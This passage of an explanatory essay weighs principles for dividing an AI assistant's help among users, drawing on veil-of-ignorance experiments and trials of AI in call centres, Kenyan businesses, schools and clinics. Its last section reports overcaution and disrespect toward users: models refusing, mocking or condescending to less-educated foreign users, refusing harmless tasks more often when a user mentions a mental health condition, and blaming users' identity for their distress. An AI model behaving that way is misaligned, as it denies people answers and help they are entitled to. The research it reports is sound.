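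In four of the studies, participants read about the harvest and saw the result as a bar chart. In study 3, they played the harvest as a game, steering a small figure around a map for a minute while the assistant moved between the fields.

The researchers recruited participants living in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded 407 people who failed questions about how the principles worked and analysed the remaining 2,101.

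### Choices behind the veil

| Study | Analysed | What was different | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst off (95% interval) | Odds ratio for keeping a choice that no longer paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | 8.6 |
| 2 | 776 | Larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | 3.8 |
| 3 | 707 | Playable game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | 3.3 |
| 4 | 213 | Players known to be bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | No clear difference |
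| 5 | 196 | Neutral labels | No clear difference | No clear difference |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a choice in two groups, here the people behind the veil and the people who knew their field. If 50 of every 100 people who knew their field chose to help the worst off (odds of 1), an odds ratio of 2.2 would mean that about 69 of every 100 people behind the veil did the same, and a ratio of 9.3 would mean that about 90 did.

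The ratio of 9.3 comes from study 1, which was small, and its interval is so wide that the true ratio could be under 3 or over 30. Studies 2 and 3 were much larger, and the researchers published their plans before collecting the data, so the ratios of 2.6 and 2.2 are more reliable. The veil changed what people chose, but probably by less than study 1 suggests.

Gabriel and McKee (2023), who both took part in the research, summarise it for the public in *How can we build human values into AI?*. One chart shows that almost three-quarters of the people behind the veil chose the worst-off principle. People who knew their field tended to choose whichever principle benefited them. So the veil stopped people from favouring their own position, as Rawls and Harsanyi both wanted. A sizeable minority behind the veil still favoured collecting the most trees.

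In study 5, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and kept the bar charts. The difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.21). Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a principle in words before they reason about it morally. Gabriel and McKee wrote that the pattern emerged in all five versions of the game, and Dolan (2023) repeated the claim in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”*, but the results in Weidinger and colleagues' paper don't support it.

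Study 5 doesn't prove that the effect disappears without words, either. With only 196 people, it could easily have missed an effect as modest as the one in study 3. Directly comparing people who read the descriptions with people who read the neutral labels would be a better test.

If the wording does matter, the reason may be self-image rather than moral reasoning. "Disadvantaged" is a loaded word, and few people like to think of themselves as refusing help to the disadvantaged, even in private. "Send the assistant where trees are scarcest" describes much the same policy but might get fewer votes. A company that polled its users on how to divide an assistant's effort would have the same problem, so it should try several wordings before relying on the answer.

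### Keeping a choice that no longer pays

Rawls thought people would keep accepting a principle of justice after learning their position. To test this, the researchers randomly gave each participant a new field after the harvest and asked which principle she would choose for another round. They were most interested in people who had gained from their principle but would now lose by it, such as someone who had chosen to help the worst off, had a poor field, and then drew a rich one.

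In study 2, 66 percent of the people in that situation who had chosen behind the veil kept the worst-off principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. By contrast, among people who had chosen the maximising principle, gained from it and then drawn a poor field, 29 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept it, compared with 33 percent of those who had known their field.

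Weidinger and colleagues conclude that choices to help the worst off are "stickier" when people make them behind the veil, because the veil makes them think about fairness. But people who chose the worst-off principle behind the veil probably already differed from those who chose it knowing their positions, because anyone who knew she had a poor field had a selfish reason to choose it.

Suppose that 30 in every 100 people would help the worst off however much they lost by it. If 100 people know that they have poor fields, all of them may choose the worst-off principle, but only the committed 30 will keep it when they move to rich fields. Now suppose that 60 of 100 people behind the veil choose it, 30 because they are committed and 30 to insure themselves against a poor field. Only the committed 30 will keep it, so the share of choosers who keep the principle rises from 30 to 50 percent although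 the veil hasn't changed anyone's convictions. That is still below 66 percent, so the veil may well have some effect of its own, but probably a smaller one than the raw figures suggest.

Among people who chose the maximising principle behind the veil and then found themselves in a poor field, fewer than a third kept it. Most should have kept it if they had chosen it because they thought the largest total was fairest. Most of those who abandoned it had perhaps been gambling on a rich field, which would make them closer to the self-interested chooser in Harsanyi's thought experiment than to convinced utilitarians.

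The extra round was also hypothetical, so people who kept a principle could lose only imaginary trees. In study 3, players' skill could change their rank in the group, which made it unclear who stood to lose from a principle. The researchers therefore left 421 of the 707 players out of this part of the analysis.

### Fairness or caution

People behind the veil might choose to help the worst off because they think it is fair, or because they fear getting the worst field themselves. Before offering the extra round, the researchers asked participants why they had chosen their principle. Two raters, who didn't know whether a participant had been behind the veil, marked each answer that mentioned fairness, equality or something similar. Participants also filled in questionnaires about their politics and their attitude to risk.

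The researchers then measured how well each of these predicted choices behind the veil, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. In study 1, mentioning fairness scored 51.2 percent, attitude to risk 6.5 percent, identifying as liberal or conservative 2.5 percent, and placing oneself on the left or the right 1.0 percent. The other studies showed a similar pattern.

The result for politics gives some hope that people with different loyalties could agree on a principle. The comparison between fairness and risk is less convincing, because the risk questionnaire measured a general attitude, while the question about reasons concerned this specific choice, and participants answered it after choosing and seeing the result. Someone who has just voted to help the most disadvantaged players will naturally say that it seemed fair, whatever her reason was at the time.

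The two motives can also appear in the same answer. One participant said they didn't know which field they would get, so "I might as well make it more fair for everyone." The raters, who were looking for mentions of fairness, would have counted this answer, but someone who was hedging could equally have given it.

Study 4 weakens the simplest version of the fairness explanation. Participants knew that the other players were bots, which can't be treated unfairly and have no use for a bonus, yet the veil still made people more likely to choose the worst-off principle. They may have applied a habit of fairness where it had no point, and mentions of fairness still predicted their choices, at 29.8 percent against 8.9 percent for risk. Or they may have been protecting their own bonus, which would also explain why people behind the veil were no longer clearly more likely to keep their principle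 afterwards.

Better evidence that caution is only part of the explanation comes from a study that wasn't about assistants. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, described five lives to 300 people in the UK, from one with a dream job and a loving family to one of illness and loneliness. In some questions, participants chose between medical options for themselves, one giving a middling life for certain and the other risking a worse life for the chance of a better one. In others, they were policymakers who could give everyone the middling life or improve some lives at the expense of others. They knew the policy would affect them too, but not how.

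As in Schildberg-Hörisch's experiment, caution alone can't explain the answers. Leaving aside questions that involved death, 73 percent of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. The typical participant gave a step down about 2.2 times the weight of a step up when choosing for herself, and about four times the weight when choosing for society. As in the harvesting game, politics made no difference. Some of the gap may come from the change of setting, since people may think differently about hospitals and governments. But the two experiments support Weidinger and colleagues' view that choices behind the veil reflect more than fear of getting the worst field.

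### Two options and many principles

Weidinger and colleagues call the worst-off principle "prioritarian", but in their methods they define it as maximising the minimum outcome in the group, which is maximin. A prioritarian would weigh how many trees the group loses for each one the poorest player gains, and would send the assistant elsewhere if the loss were large enough. The assistant in study 3 fitted neither description exactly, since it mainly helped the players in the two poorer fields rather than only the poorest player.

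The label matters because people with quite different views can make the same choice between two extremes. Suppose we could give all four units of effort to Ben, which leaves Ana at 4 and Ben at 28, or all four to Ana, which leaves her at 12 and Ben at 16. Under the Atkinson form, anyone whose γ is above about 0.38 will vote for Ana. Someone with a γ of 0.4 would give two units to each if she could divide the effort, but she votes the same way as someone who thinks Ana should get everything, however little it helps her. Egalitarians who want to narrow the gap and people who want a guaranteed minimum for everyone may also vote for Ana.

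The vote in the harvesting game therefore shows that most people behind the veil rejected maximising the number of trees when the only alternative was to help the worst off, but not which of the rival principles they accepted. Weidinger and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that later studies offer a guaranteed minimum, equal benefits for everyone, or equal time with each player. It would help just as much to vary how many trees the other players lose for each one the poorest player gains, from two to five to fifty. The ratio at which people stopped choosing to help the poorest player would show roughly how much priority they give to the worst off.

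An earlier study did offer more options. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people in the United States which of four drinks a hotel manager should serve to two guests. Both guests would get the same drink, and participants could see how much each guest would enjoy it. In one of the choices, each drink was best under a different rule:

| Drink | Less happy guest | Happier guest | Total | Rule that favours it |
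|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 7 | Smallest gap |
| Second | 5 | 8 | 13 | Maximin |
| Third | 4 | 11 | 15 | Largest total |
| Fourth | 2 | 12 | 14 | Highest single score |

Each participant made 20 choices, and the researchers worked out which mixture of rules best explained their choices. Maximin was the leading rule when participants were deciding for other people. It made little difference whether the manager was a human or a robot, or whether the guests were friends or strangers.

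Participants who had to imagine being one of the guests, without knowing which, clearly cared more about the total than participants who were choosing for others did. When the researchers fitted one set of weights to everybody in this group, maximin got 0.52 and the largest total got 0.48. The group had only 33 people, so the exact split is uncertain.

This result need not contradict the one from the harvesting game, because the two studies made different comparisons. Weidinger and colleagues compared people behind a veil with people who knew their own position, while Gates and colleagues compared them with outsiders who had nothing to gain. A veil stops the owner of a rich field from voting for himself, but it also gives a neutral judge a personal stake, and so a reason to gamble on a good result. A company that wants impartial advice might therefore find more support for the worst off if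 it asked people to judge on behalf of other users than if it asked them to imagine being any user.

In two further experiments, the manager could serve the same guests two or three drinks. Participants mostly tried to help whichever guest would be less happy across all the drinks, and accepted that a guest might do badly in a single round. If people feel the same about an AI assistant, they may not mind a short answer today as long as the same user doesn't keep getting short answers.

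But neither guest starts out worse off than the other, so the hotel scenario doesn't test whether people would give priority to someone who was already struggling.

### Other countries and other tasks

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the harvesting game with new human participants. Deck and colleagues offered a floor to groups of language models, which were dividing income.

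There is also little evidence from outside the UK. In an interview with Dolan, the researchers noted that earlier veil experiments had taken place in India, Sweden and the United States, and said they would like to see their own repeated across regions and cultures. The closest study so far is *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which surveyed 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia and 205 in China. Participants imagined a medical, financial or educational situation and chose between two AI systems with different traits. Their answers may help a company design a product for each country, but participants were choosing a system for their own imagined situation rather than a principle for everyone who uses it.

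The veil in the harvesting game was also thin. It hid which field a participant would get, but she still knew her own income, health and schooling. Neuman observes that a wealthy person who reasons behind a veil still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy. That experience matters a good deal when people have to imagine needs they have never had, though it hardly matters with trees, because everyone wants more of them.

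*False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) examines such a case by asking 987 Americans, about a fifth of whom were claiming welfare, whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program to handle an application. The program was between one and six weeks faster, but wrongly rejected between 5 and 30 percent more people. A six-week wait is worse for someone without money for food in the meantime, and a wrongful rejection is worse for someone who couldn't manage an appeal. "False consensus" is the tendency to assume that other people share one's own preferences. Someone who has never claimed a benefit could choose in good faith behind a veil of ignorance and still misjudge what claimants would want.

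Weidinger and Gabriel told Nautilus, a science magazine, that their experiments were a proof of concept with a fairly small number of people in one country, and that such experiments can't replace democratic ways of choosing principles. They still think that giving priority to the worst off is a good starting point for building AI systems. That is reasonable if it means that developers should check how the worst off fare before they settle on a policy. The experiments don't support maximin as a rule for dividing an assistant's effort, since participants couldn't choose anything between the two extremes.

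*Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over whether Rawls's principles apply to private companies. On one view, they apply only to institutions that can use legal force. Weidinger and colleagues can avoid this dispute because they use the veil as a procedure for choosing principles and don't need Rawls's theory to cover companies. But they then need some other reason why a company should be bound by what people choose behind the veil.

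Even for people who accept the procedure, results from a game about trees may not apply to an assistant's ordinary work. Everyone in the game could see who was disadvantaged, and this information was always correct. An assistant that gets one badly spelled question about a lease can't be sure whether the user is disadvantaged. Gabriel and McKee also acknowledge that the effects of each principle were unusually clear in the game.

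The disadvantage in the game was also unrelated to how well off participants were outside it. The draw could give the sparsest field to a wealthy solicitor and the densest to a cleaner on a low wage. On the usual version of prioritarianism, which looks at whole lives, the cleaner would still have the stronger claim, because a bad field in an eleven-minute study barely affects how anyone's life goes. Nobody in the game had earned their position, either. Participants might think differently about users who were worse off partly through their own choices, or who paid for better service.

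The small stakes rule out one utilitarian reason for giving up trees to help the worst off, which is that money means more to the poor. The harvest bonus was at most £1.50, and an extra 20p is worth about the same to someone who has earned 50p as to someone who has earned a pound. But losing a bonus is much less serious than losing a home, and many people who would protect a player from a bad round might want even stronger protection for a tenant facing eviction.

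The researchers designed the game so that the assistant always collected more trees in the richer fields. Otherwise, the two principles would have led to the same choice, and the experiment couldn't have compared them. But an assistant may do more for a beginner than for an expert, in which case the two principles wouldn't conflict.

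## Who gains from a unit of help

How often the principles conflict in practice depends on whether worse-off people like Ana gain more or less from the same help than people like Ben. The help might also harm Ana. In that case nobody would want to give it to her, and the question is whether Ben should still get it.

Experiments with workers, pupils and business owners have found people in each of these positions, and which position a person is in seems to depend heavily on the kind of task.

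### Novices with an expert's lines

The best-known evidence that weaker workers gain more comes from a large company that sells business software. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents as the company gradually introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents who had it resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average.

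Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked the agents by their earlier speed, the share of problems they resolved and their customers' satisfaction. The bottom fifth resolved 36 percent more problems per hour with the assistant. The top fifth showed no significant change in productivity, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Less experienced agents also gained more. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six.

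Managers chose who got the assistant first, so this wasn't a randomised experiment, and they might have favoured agents who were already improving. The average gain was at least as large when the researchers used the date an agent's team adopted the assistant instead of the agent's own date. Agents also tend to recover from a bad month without any help, which could exaggerate the weakest agents' gains, but the researchers found little sign of this.

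The most likely explanation is that the assistant passed on the habits of good agents. After agents started using it, the weaker ones began to write more like the stronger ones. The best agents had little to learn from their own methods, and the suggestions may have distracted them or led them to settle for adequate replies.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern, with a clearer loss at the top, from a randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company. An AI assistant drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each customer's chat. Agents with low ratings improved most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem within three days. These agents used the suggestions less than others, so they probably weren't relying on them too much. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how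 these agents handled several chats at once, because they spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly later on.

This need not create a conflict between strong and weak agents. The company could switch the assistant off for the top fifth, or let them switch it off themselves, without taking anything from the bottom fifth, and all the principles would favour doing so.

Agents in one company tend to have fairly similar schooling, because the company hired them for the same job. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with a wider range of people, 1,174 adults in Argentina. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The experiment compared people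 who had an assistant based on GPT-4.1 with people who did not, and people who had completed most of a degree with people who had not.

Without the assistant, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). With it, the gap was 0.14, about a quarter as large. Both groups improved, but the less educated group improved more.

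The participants then answered questions about the same problem without any assistance. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than those who hadn't, and the less educated kept a small part of their gain, but a gap of 0.2 standard deviations reappeared between the education groups. People who had relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task even if they put in little work themselves, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked at the task. An assistant can therefore help someone write a letter without making them much better at writing letters.

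### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite pattern among 640 small business owners in Kenya. About half, chosen at random, could consult an adviser based on GPT-4 over WhatsApp. The adviser usually answered a question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners received a business training guide, which almost none of them seem to have used.

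The researchers tracked profits and revenues in four surveys after the adviser arrived and found no detectable effect on average. They had planned to compare owners whose businesses were above or below the median before it arrived. In the published version, Otis and colleagues report that the adviser made the weaker half do nearly 10 percent worse, and that the stronger half "may have benefited" by over 15 percent.

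The hedge is justified. In the 2024 version, which put the weaker half's loss at about 8 percent, the estimated effect on that half was −0.09 standard deviations (95 percent interval −0.15 to −0.03). For the stronger half it was 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38), so the true effect could be large or zero. In the appendix to the published version, Otis and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons and report p-values of 0.02 for the weaker half, 0.09 for the stronger half and 0.02 for the difference between them. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, the evidence of harm to the weaker owners is firmer than the evidence of benefit to the stronger ones.

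For a rough calculation, suppose that profits are an owner's whole income and that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so a given percentage change matters equally to rich and poor. A 10 percent loss then lowers each weaker owner's wellbeing by 0.105 units, and a 15 percent gain raises each stronger owner's by 0.140. If the choice is between giving the adviser to everyone and giving it to no one, a utilitarian would give it to everyone. A prioritarian would refuse if she gave each unit of wellbeing lost by the weaker owners more than about 1.33 times the weight of a unit gained by the stronger owners. But if the true gain were below 11 percent, which is well within the interval, the utilitarian would refuse as well.

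Giving the adviser only to the stronger half would avoid the harm. Utilitarians and prioritarians would both prefer that to giving it to no one, while a telic egalitarian would regret the wider gap. A relational egalitarian might reasonably object to a company deciding that a struggling shopkeeper can't be trusted with advice.

### Copying and judging

The two halves asked the adviser similar questions and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a program to predict which half an owner belonged to from her questions, and it did no better than chance. But the two halves differed in what they did next. When describing recent changes to their businesses, 39 percent of weaker owners in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising. The share was about 12 percentage points higher among weaker owners with the adviser. Stronger owners were more likely to describe changes that suited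 their own business. For example, the owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and others found ways to keep working during power cuts.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers randomised who got the adviser, but not which suggestions owners followed, and they looked for the explanation after seeing the results. Weaker owners may have had less money to spend on the better ideas, as well as poorer judgement about which ones to follow.

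Still, it fits the difference between the settings. A support agent usually faces a problem that many colleagues have already solved, and she can often send a good suggested reply almost unchanged. A shopkeeper has to decide which problem to work on, which of two dozen suggestions applies to her street, and whether she can risk being wrong. The assistant gives a weaker support agent the skill she lacks, but it gives the shopkeeper more options, which are worth most to someone who can already tell good ones from bad.

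Who gains also depends on how an employer divides the work. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on employment, describes a sales trial in which a chatbot filtered out uninterested customers before 40 human agents took over. The less skilled agents became slower because only the difficult conversations were left for them, while the skilled agents kept their speed or improved it. The trial was small, but it shows that the same kind of technology can favour experts when it takes over the easy work and novices when it assists them.

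The results conflict even within one occupation. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 programmers in which the less experienced gained more, and a study of over 160,000 programmers in which the gains went mainly to the experienced. So we can't yet say who benefits more from help with coding, let alone from an assistant that answers questions on any subject.

GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and is far weaker than the models on sale in December 2026. A better model would probably give fewer bad suggestions, which should help the people who are worst at spotting them. But its advice still couldn't take a shop's costs into account unless somebody supplied them.

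### Schools and clinics

When people worry about the disadvantaged, they usually think of settings more like schools and clinics than call centres. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested an AI tutor called Medly in English secondary schools. For four weeks, pupils revised a science topic either with Medly or on their own by other means. The Medly group scored about 2.6 marks higher on a 35-mark test.

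The researchers compared pupils by whether they qualified for the Pupil Premium, extra money that the government gives schools for disadvantaged children. The estimated gain was 0.28 standard deviations for these pupils and 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the interval for the difference in marks ran from −2.25 to 3.39, so a real difference nearly as large as the average gain is also possible. About 31 percent of pupils did not take the final test, and more dropped out of the control group than out of the group using Medly. The trial is therefore not good evidence that Medly helped disadvantaged pupils more or less than others, or that it helped both equally.

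In health care, help often reaches people through someone else. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. A language model checked some officers' notes and flagged possible mistakes to them, at a cost of about four US cents per patient.

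In the 2026 trial, officers with the model wrote better notes and treatment plans. An earlier study of almost 40,000 visits in the same clinics, by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), had found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Yet in the trial, treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0 percent of the rest. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the model, but the uncertainty interval included no effect, so patients may have benefited a little or not at all.

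Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied with a patient's age or sex, or with the time of the visit. They didn't report results by patients' income, which a prioritarian would most like to know. They also found that good advice often went unused. Experts judged about 92 percent of a sample of the model's most serious warnings to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice in full only about a fifth of the time.

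### Low skill, low wellbeing and low pay

None of these studies measures who is worse off in the sense the principles require. The bottom fifth in the software company were bad at customer support, or new to it. One might be a graduate in her first job, from a comfortable family, while one of the top fifth might be supporting four children on the same wage. Claire, the millionaire who had never filled in a tax form, would count as low-skilled in a trial of tax advice. A finding that novices gain more is therefore a reason for a utilitarian to help novices, but a prioritarian can't infer from it that the help is reaching people with bad lives.

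The Kenyan results come closer to measuring lifelong disadvantage than a ranking of call-centre staff does, because many small traders live mostly on their profits. But over half of the owners had finished college, and an owner with poor profits may have a spouse with a salary. Schooling in the Argentine experiment and the Pupil Premium in England are also closer measures, though neither identifies the worst-off individuals.

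Higher productivity also doesn't necessarily mean higher pay. An agent on an hourly wage who resolves 36 percent more problems earns the same until her employer raises her wage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that they couldn't observe wages or hiring, and that firms might respond by hiring more novices or by looking for systems that replace them. The agents did gain in other ways. Customers were politer and asked for a manager less often, and new agents were less likely to quit. These changes improve working life, but comparing them with a skilled agent's loss is much harder than comparing two figures for problems solved per hour.

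### Changing the size of the benefit

Aid organisations have faced the same problem for longer. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) used data on a charity's cash payments in rural Kenya to test whether the poorest households also gained most. In the 2022 version, they compared the half of households they predicted would be poorest without the money with the half they predicted would gain most from it. The first group consumed 45 percent less per person, but the increase in consumption was 64 percent larger in the second. In their analysis, only an extremely strong preference for redistribution justified giving money solely to the poorest.

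The findings about cash may not carry over to advice, partly because the most important predictor was household size, which has no obvious counterpart for a chatbot. The more useful lesson is the suggestion that an aid programme might also remove whatever stops the most deprived from benefiting. This may be cheaper with an assistant than with cash, because a company can change what a unit of effort consists of.

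Suppose a Kenyan coffee seller charges 50 shillings for a cup that costs her 40 to make, and asks an AI assistant how to attract more customers. If it suggests a 10 percent discount and she agrees, her profit will fall from 10 shillings a cup to 5, and she will have to sell twice as many cups to earn what she did before. An assistant that first asked about her costs could calculate this for her. It could also recommend one idea instead of five, suggest that she try it for a week, and ask afterwards how it went.

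Otis and colleagues recommend measures of this kind in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, a later article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Their suggestions include questions about the user's situation, checklists, warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins, and a human adviser for important decisions. Their experiment didn't test any of these measures.

Evidence from tutoring is encouraging but indirect. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in five British schools. Tutors praised the team's model for drafting questions that made pupils think instead of giving them the answer. Pupils who had the model's support solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for those who had only human tutors. The trial compared whole ways of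 tutoring, so we can't attribute the difference to the questions alone.

Waiting for people to ask may also miss those who need help most. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) reports that lower-performing students used an AI tutor less than their classmates. When human tutors joined in, students one standard deviation below the average gained an extra 0.15 standard deviations on state tests, although students as a whole did not gain significantly. The study's next step was to have tutors approach the weaker students and wait for the stronger ones to ask. It is unclear whether a message from a chatbot would work as well as one from a person.

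If a few questions turned the coffee seller's loss into a gain larger than her stronger competitor's, the principles would agree again. Trials of AI advisers for small businesses may help show whether this would happen. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) is a trial in Kampala that was registered in June, and *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026) has its final survey planned for 2027. The Kenyan owners at least received advice of similar quality however their businesses were doing. An assistant that gave disadvantaged users poorer answers would put them further behind before they had made any choices.

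## Accuracy, refusals and caution when a user's disadvantage is stated

Researchers can test whether a model gives disadvantaged users poorer answers by asking it the same question many times and changing only a few lines about who is asking. Those lines state the user's disadvantage, so the model doesn't have to guess it.

How the model should use a user's stated disadvantage depends on the question. The boiling point of water is the same for everyone, but the best way to explain boiling may differ from user to user, and the best advice on paying off a debt certainly does.

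### Facts that should be the same for everyone

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, both with and without a short biography before each question. One biography described Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate, and another described Alexei, a man from a small Russian village who had little schooling and liked fishing and mending old cars. A thousand of the questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 817 came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

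On the questions about misconceptions, all three models did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native English speakers than with no biography. On the science questions, Claude again did worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's scores barely changed.

A further comparison separated schooling from nationality by using biographies with very similar wording. These are Claude's results:

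| Biography | Science questions correct | Misconception questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 78.2% |
| American, highly educated | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 74.1% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 66.2% |

Being Iranian made almost no difference to accuracy for highly educated users, and having little education made a modest difference for Americans. Accuracy dropped sharply for Iranians with little education. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this comparison. Llama's science score fell from 88.7 percent to between 66 and 77 percent whichever biography it was given, including the highly educated American's, so much of its drop probably had nothing to do with disadvantage.

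Refusals followed the same pattern as Claude's errors. Claude declined to choose an answer 10.9 percent of the time for less educated foreigners, compared with 3.61 percent with no biography, 3.01 percent for less educated Americans and 3.77 percent for highly educated foreigners. The other two models refused hardly any group more often than they refused users with no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users and in under 1 percent of its refusals to highly educated users.

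Some of these replies look more like confusion about who was speaking than a judgement about Alexei. When asked about the amniotic egg, Claude answered as a countryman who had never had much "schoolin'", as if the biography were a role to play. Other replies more clearly reflect a judgement about the user. Claude told one user that a technical question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences". It wouldn't say when in the cycle ovulation usually occurs, because the subject had nothing to do with fishing, old cars or village life, though it answered correctly for other users.

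None of the principles of distribution supports refusing Alexei. The correct answer took no more resources to produce than the refusal, and nobody else gained anything from the refusal.

The biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit, and few people describe their hobbies before asking a science question. But many assistants now store facts about their users and add them to later conversations, so a model may well receive a note about a user's village life along with a question about ovulation. Alexei's biography was also in broken English, so Claude had a sample of his writing as well as a statement about his schooling. The broken English may matter by itself, since Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found in *Lost in Translation* that 34 models gave lower-quality answers to the least fluent prompts.

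### Newer models

The published version of the paper came out in March 2026, but its tests used models from 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated them on the strongest models of December 2026. Later studies have varied what users say about themselves in other ways, with mixed results.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) finds that newer model families, except Google's Gemma, refuse fewer harmless requests, and that the choice of model affects refusals more than the kind of person the prompt describes. On 610 mental health conversations, *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) records ten refusals from Claude Opus 5, three from Claude Fable 5 and none from the other 18 models. Those conversations didn't vary the user's background, so refusal rates could still differ between users from different backgrounds even if the average is low.

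A difference does appear when models act as agents, using tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave models harmless tasks with no biography, with a bland one about an office job and a taste for films, or with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8 percent of the tasks with no biography, 38.1 percent with the bland one and 46.0 percent with the added sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 19.3, 27.8 and 32.4 percent, respectively.

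So more than half of the increase in refusals for Opus came from the films and the office job. The tasks were harmless versions of malicious ones, which may be why it already refused so many. The extra effect of the mental health sentence was usually modest and not always statistically reliable. Still, nearly 8 percentage points more refusals is a large penalty for one sentence that has no bearing on the task. In a smaller test, sentences about a physical disability or a chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect.

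Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two small models refused more often for users who stated that they were Black, when asked to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White", to each of more than a thousand social media posts by people in distress, many of them suicidal. By contrast, none of the six models they tested, which included the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, refused members of marginalised groups more often than others. The models also recognised the risk of suicide and offered crisis lines at nearly the same rates.

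The models explained a writer's distress differently depending on the writer's stated identity. In reply to a post about worries over rent, one model sympathised over "financial worries" when the writer was White but referred to "your immigration status" when the writer was an immigrant, though nothing in the post connected the rent worries to immigration status. In one of the two collections of suicidal posts, Gemini blamed the writer's identity in 8.7 percent of replies to marginalised groups and 0.3 percent of other replies. For immigrants, the figure was 34 percent. Yet across all the models, fewer than 3 percent of replies to immigrants mentioned a service for immigrants.

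Goel and colleagues used another model to label the replies, and one of the researchers checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 49. They point out that some of the guesses may have been right. An immigrant worried about rent may also be worried about a visa. But a test that counts only refusals and crisis hotline numbers would give these models a perfect score, even when they replaced a user's own explanation for her misery with a guess.

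Stored memories can distort answers too. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on emotional understanding. A typical question was how Kevin will feel about an unexpected promotion. The answers shouldn't depend on the user, and the researchers removed questions where they reasonably might. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 got 84.9 percent right with no memory of the user, 81.6 percent when its memory described someone wealthy and well connected, and 76.6 percent when it described someone facing hardship. Several other strong models were also more accurate for advantaged users, though usually by a smaller margin, and one small model was clearly more accurate for disadvantaged users.

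Fang and colleagues then trained two small models on 500 examples that rewarded correct answers that ignored the personal details. In one model, the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. In the other, a gap of 5.5 points in favour of the advantaged became a gap of 2.3 points in favour of the disadvantaged. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions. The result is encouraging for questions like Kevin's, but a model that had learned to ignore hardship altogether would give poor advice about debt.

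### Simpler explanations for poorer students

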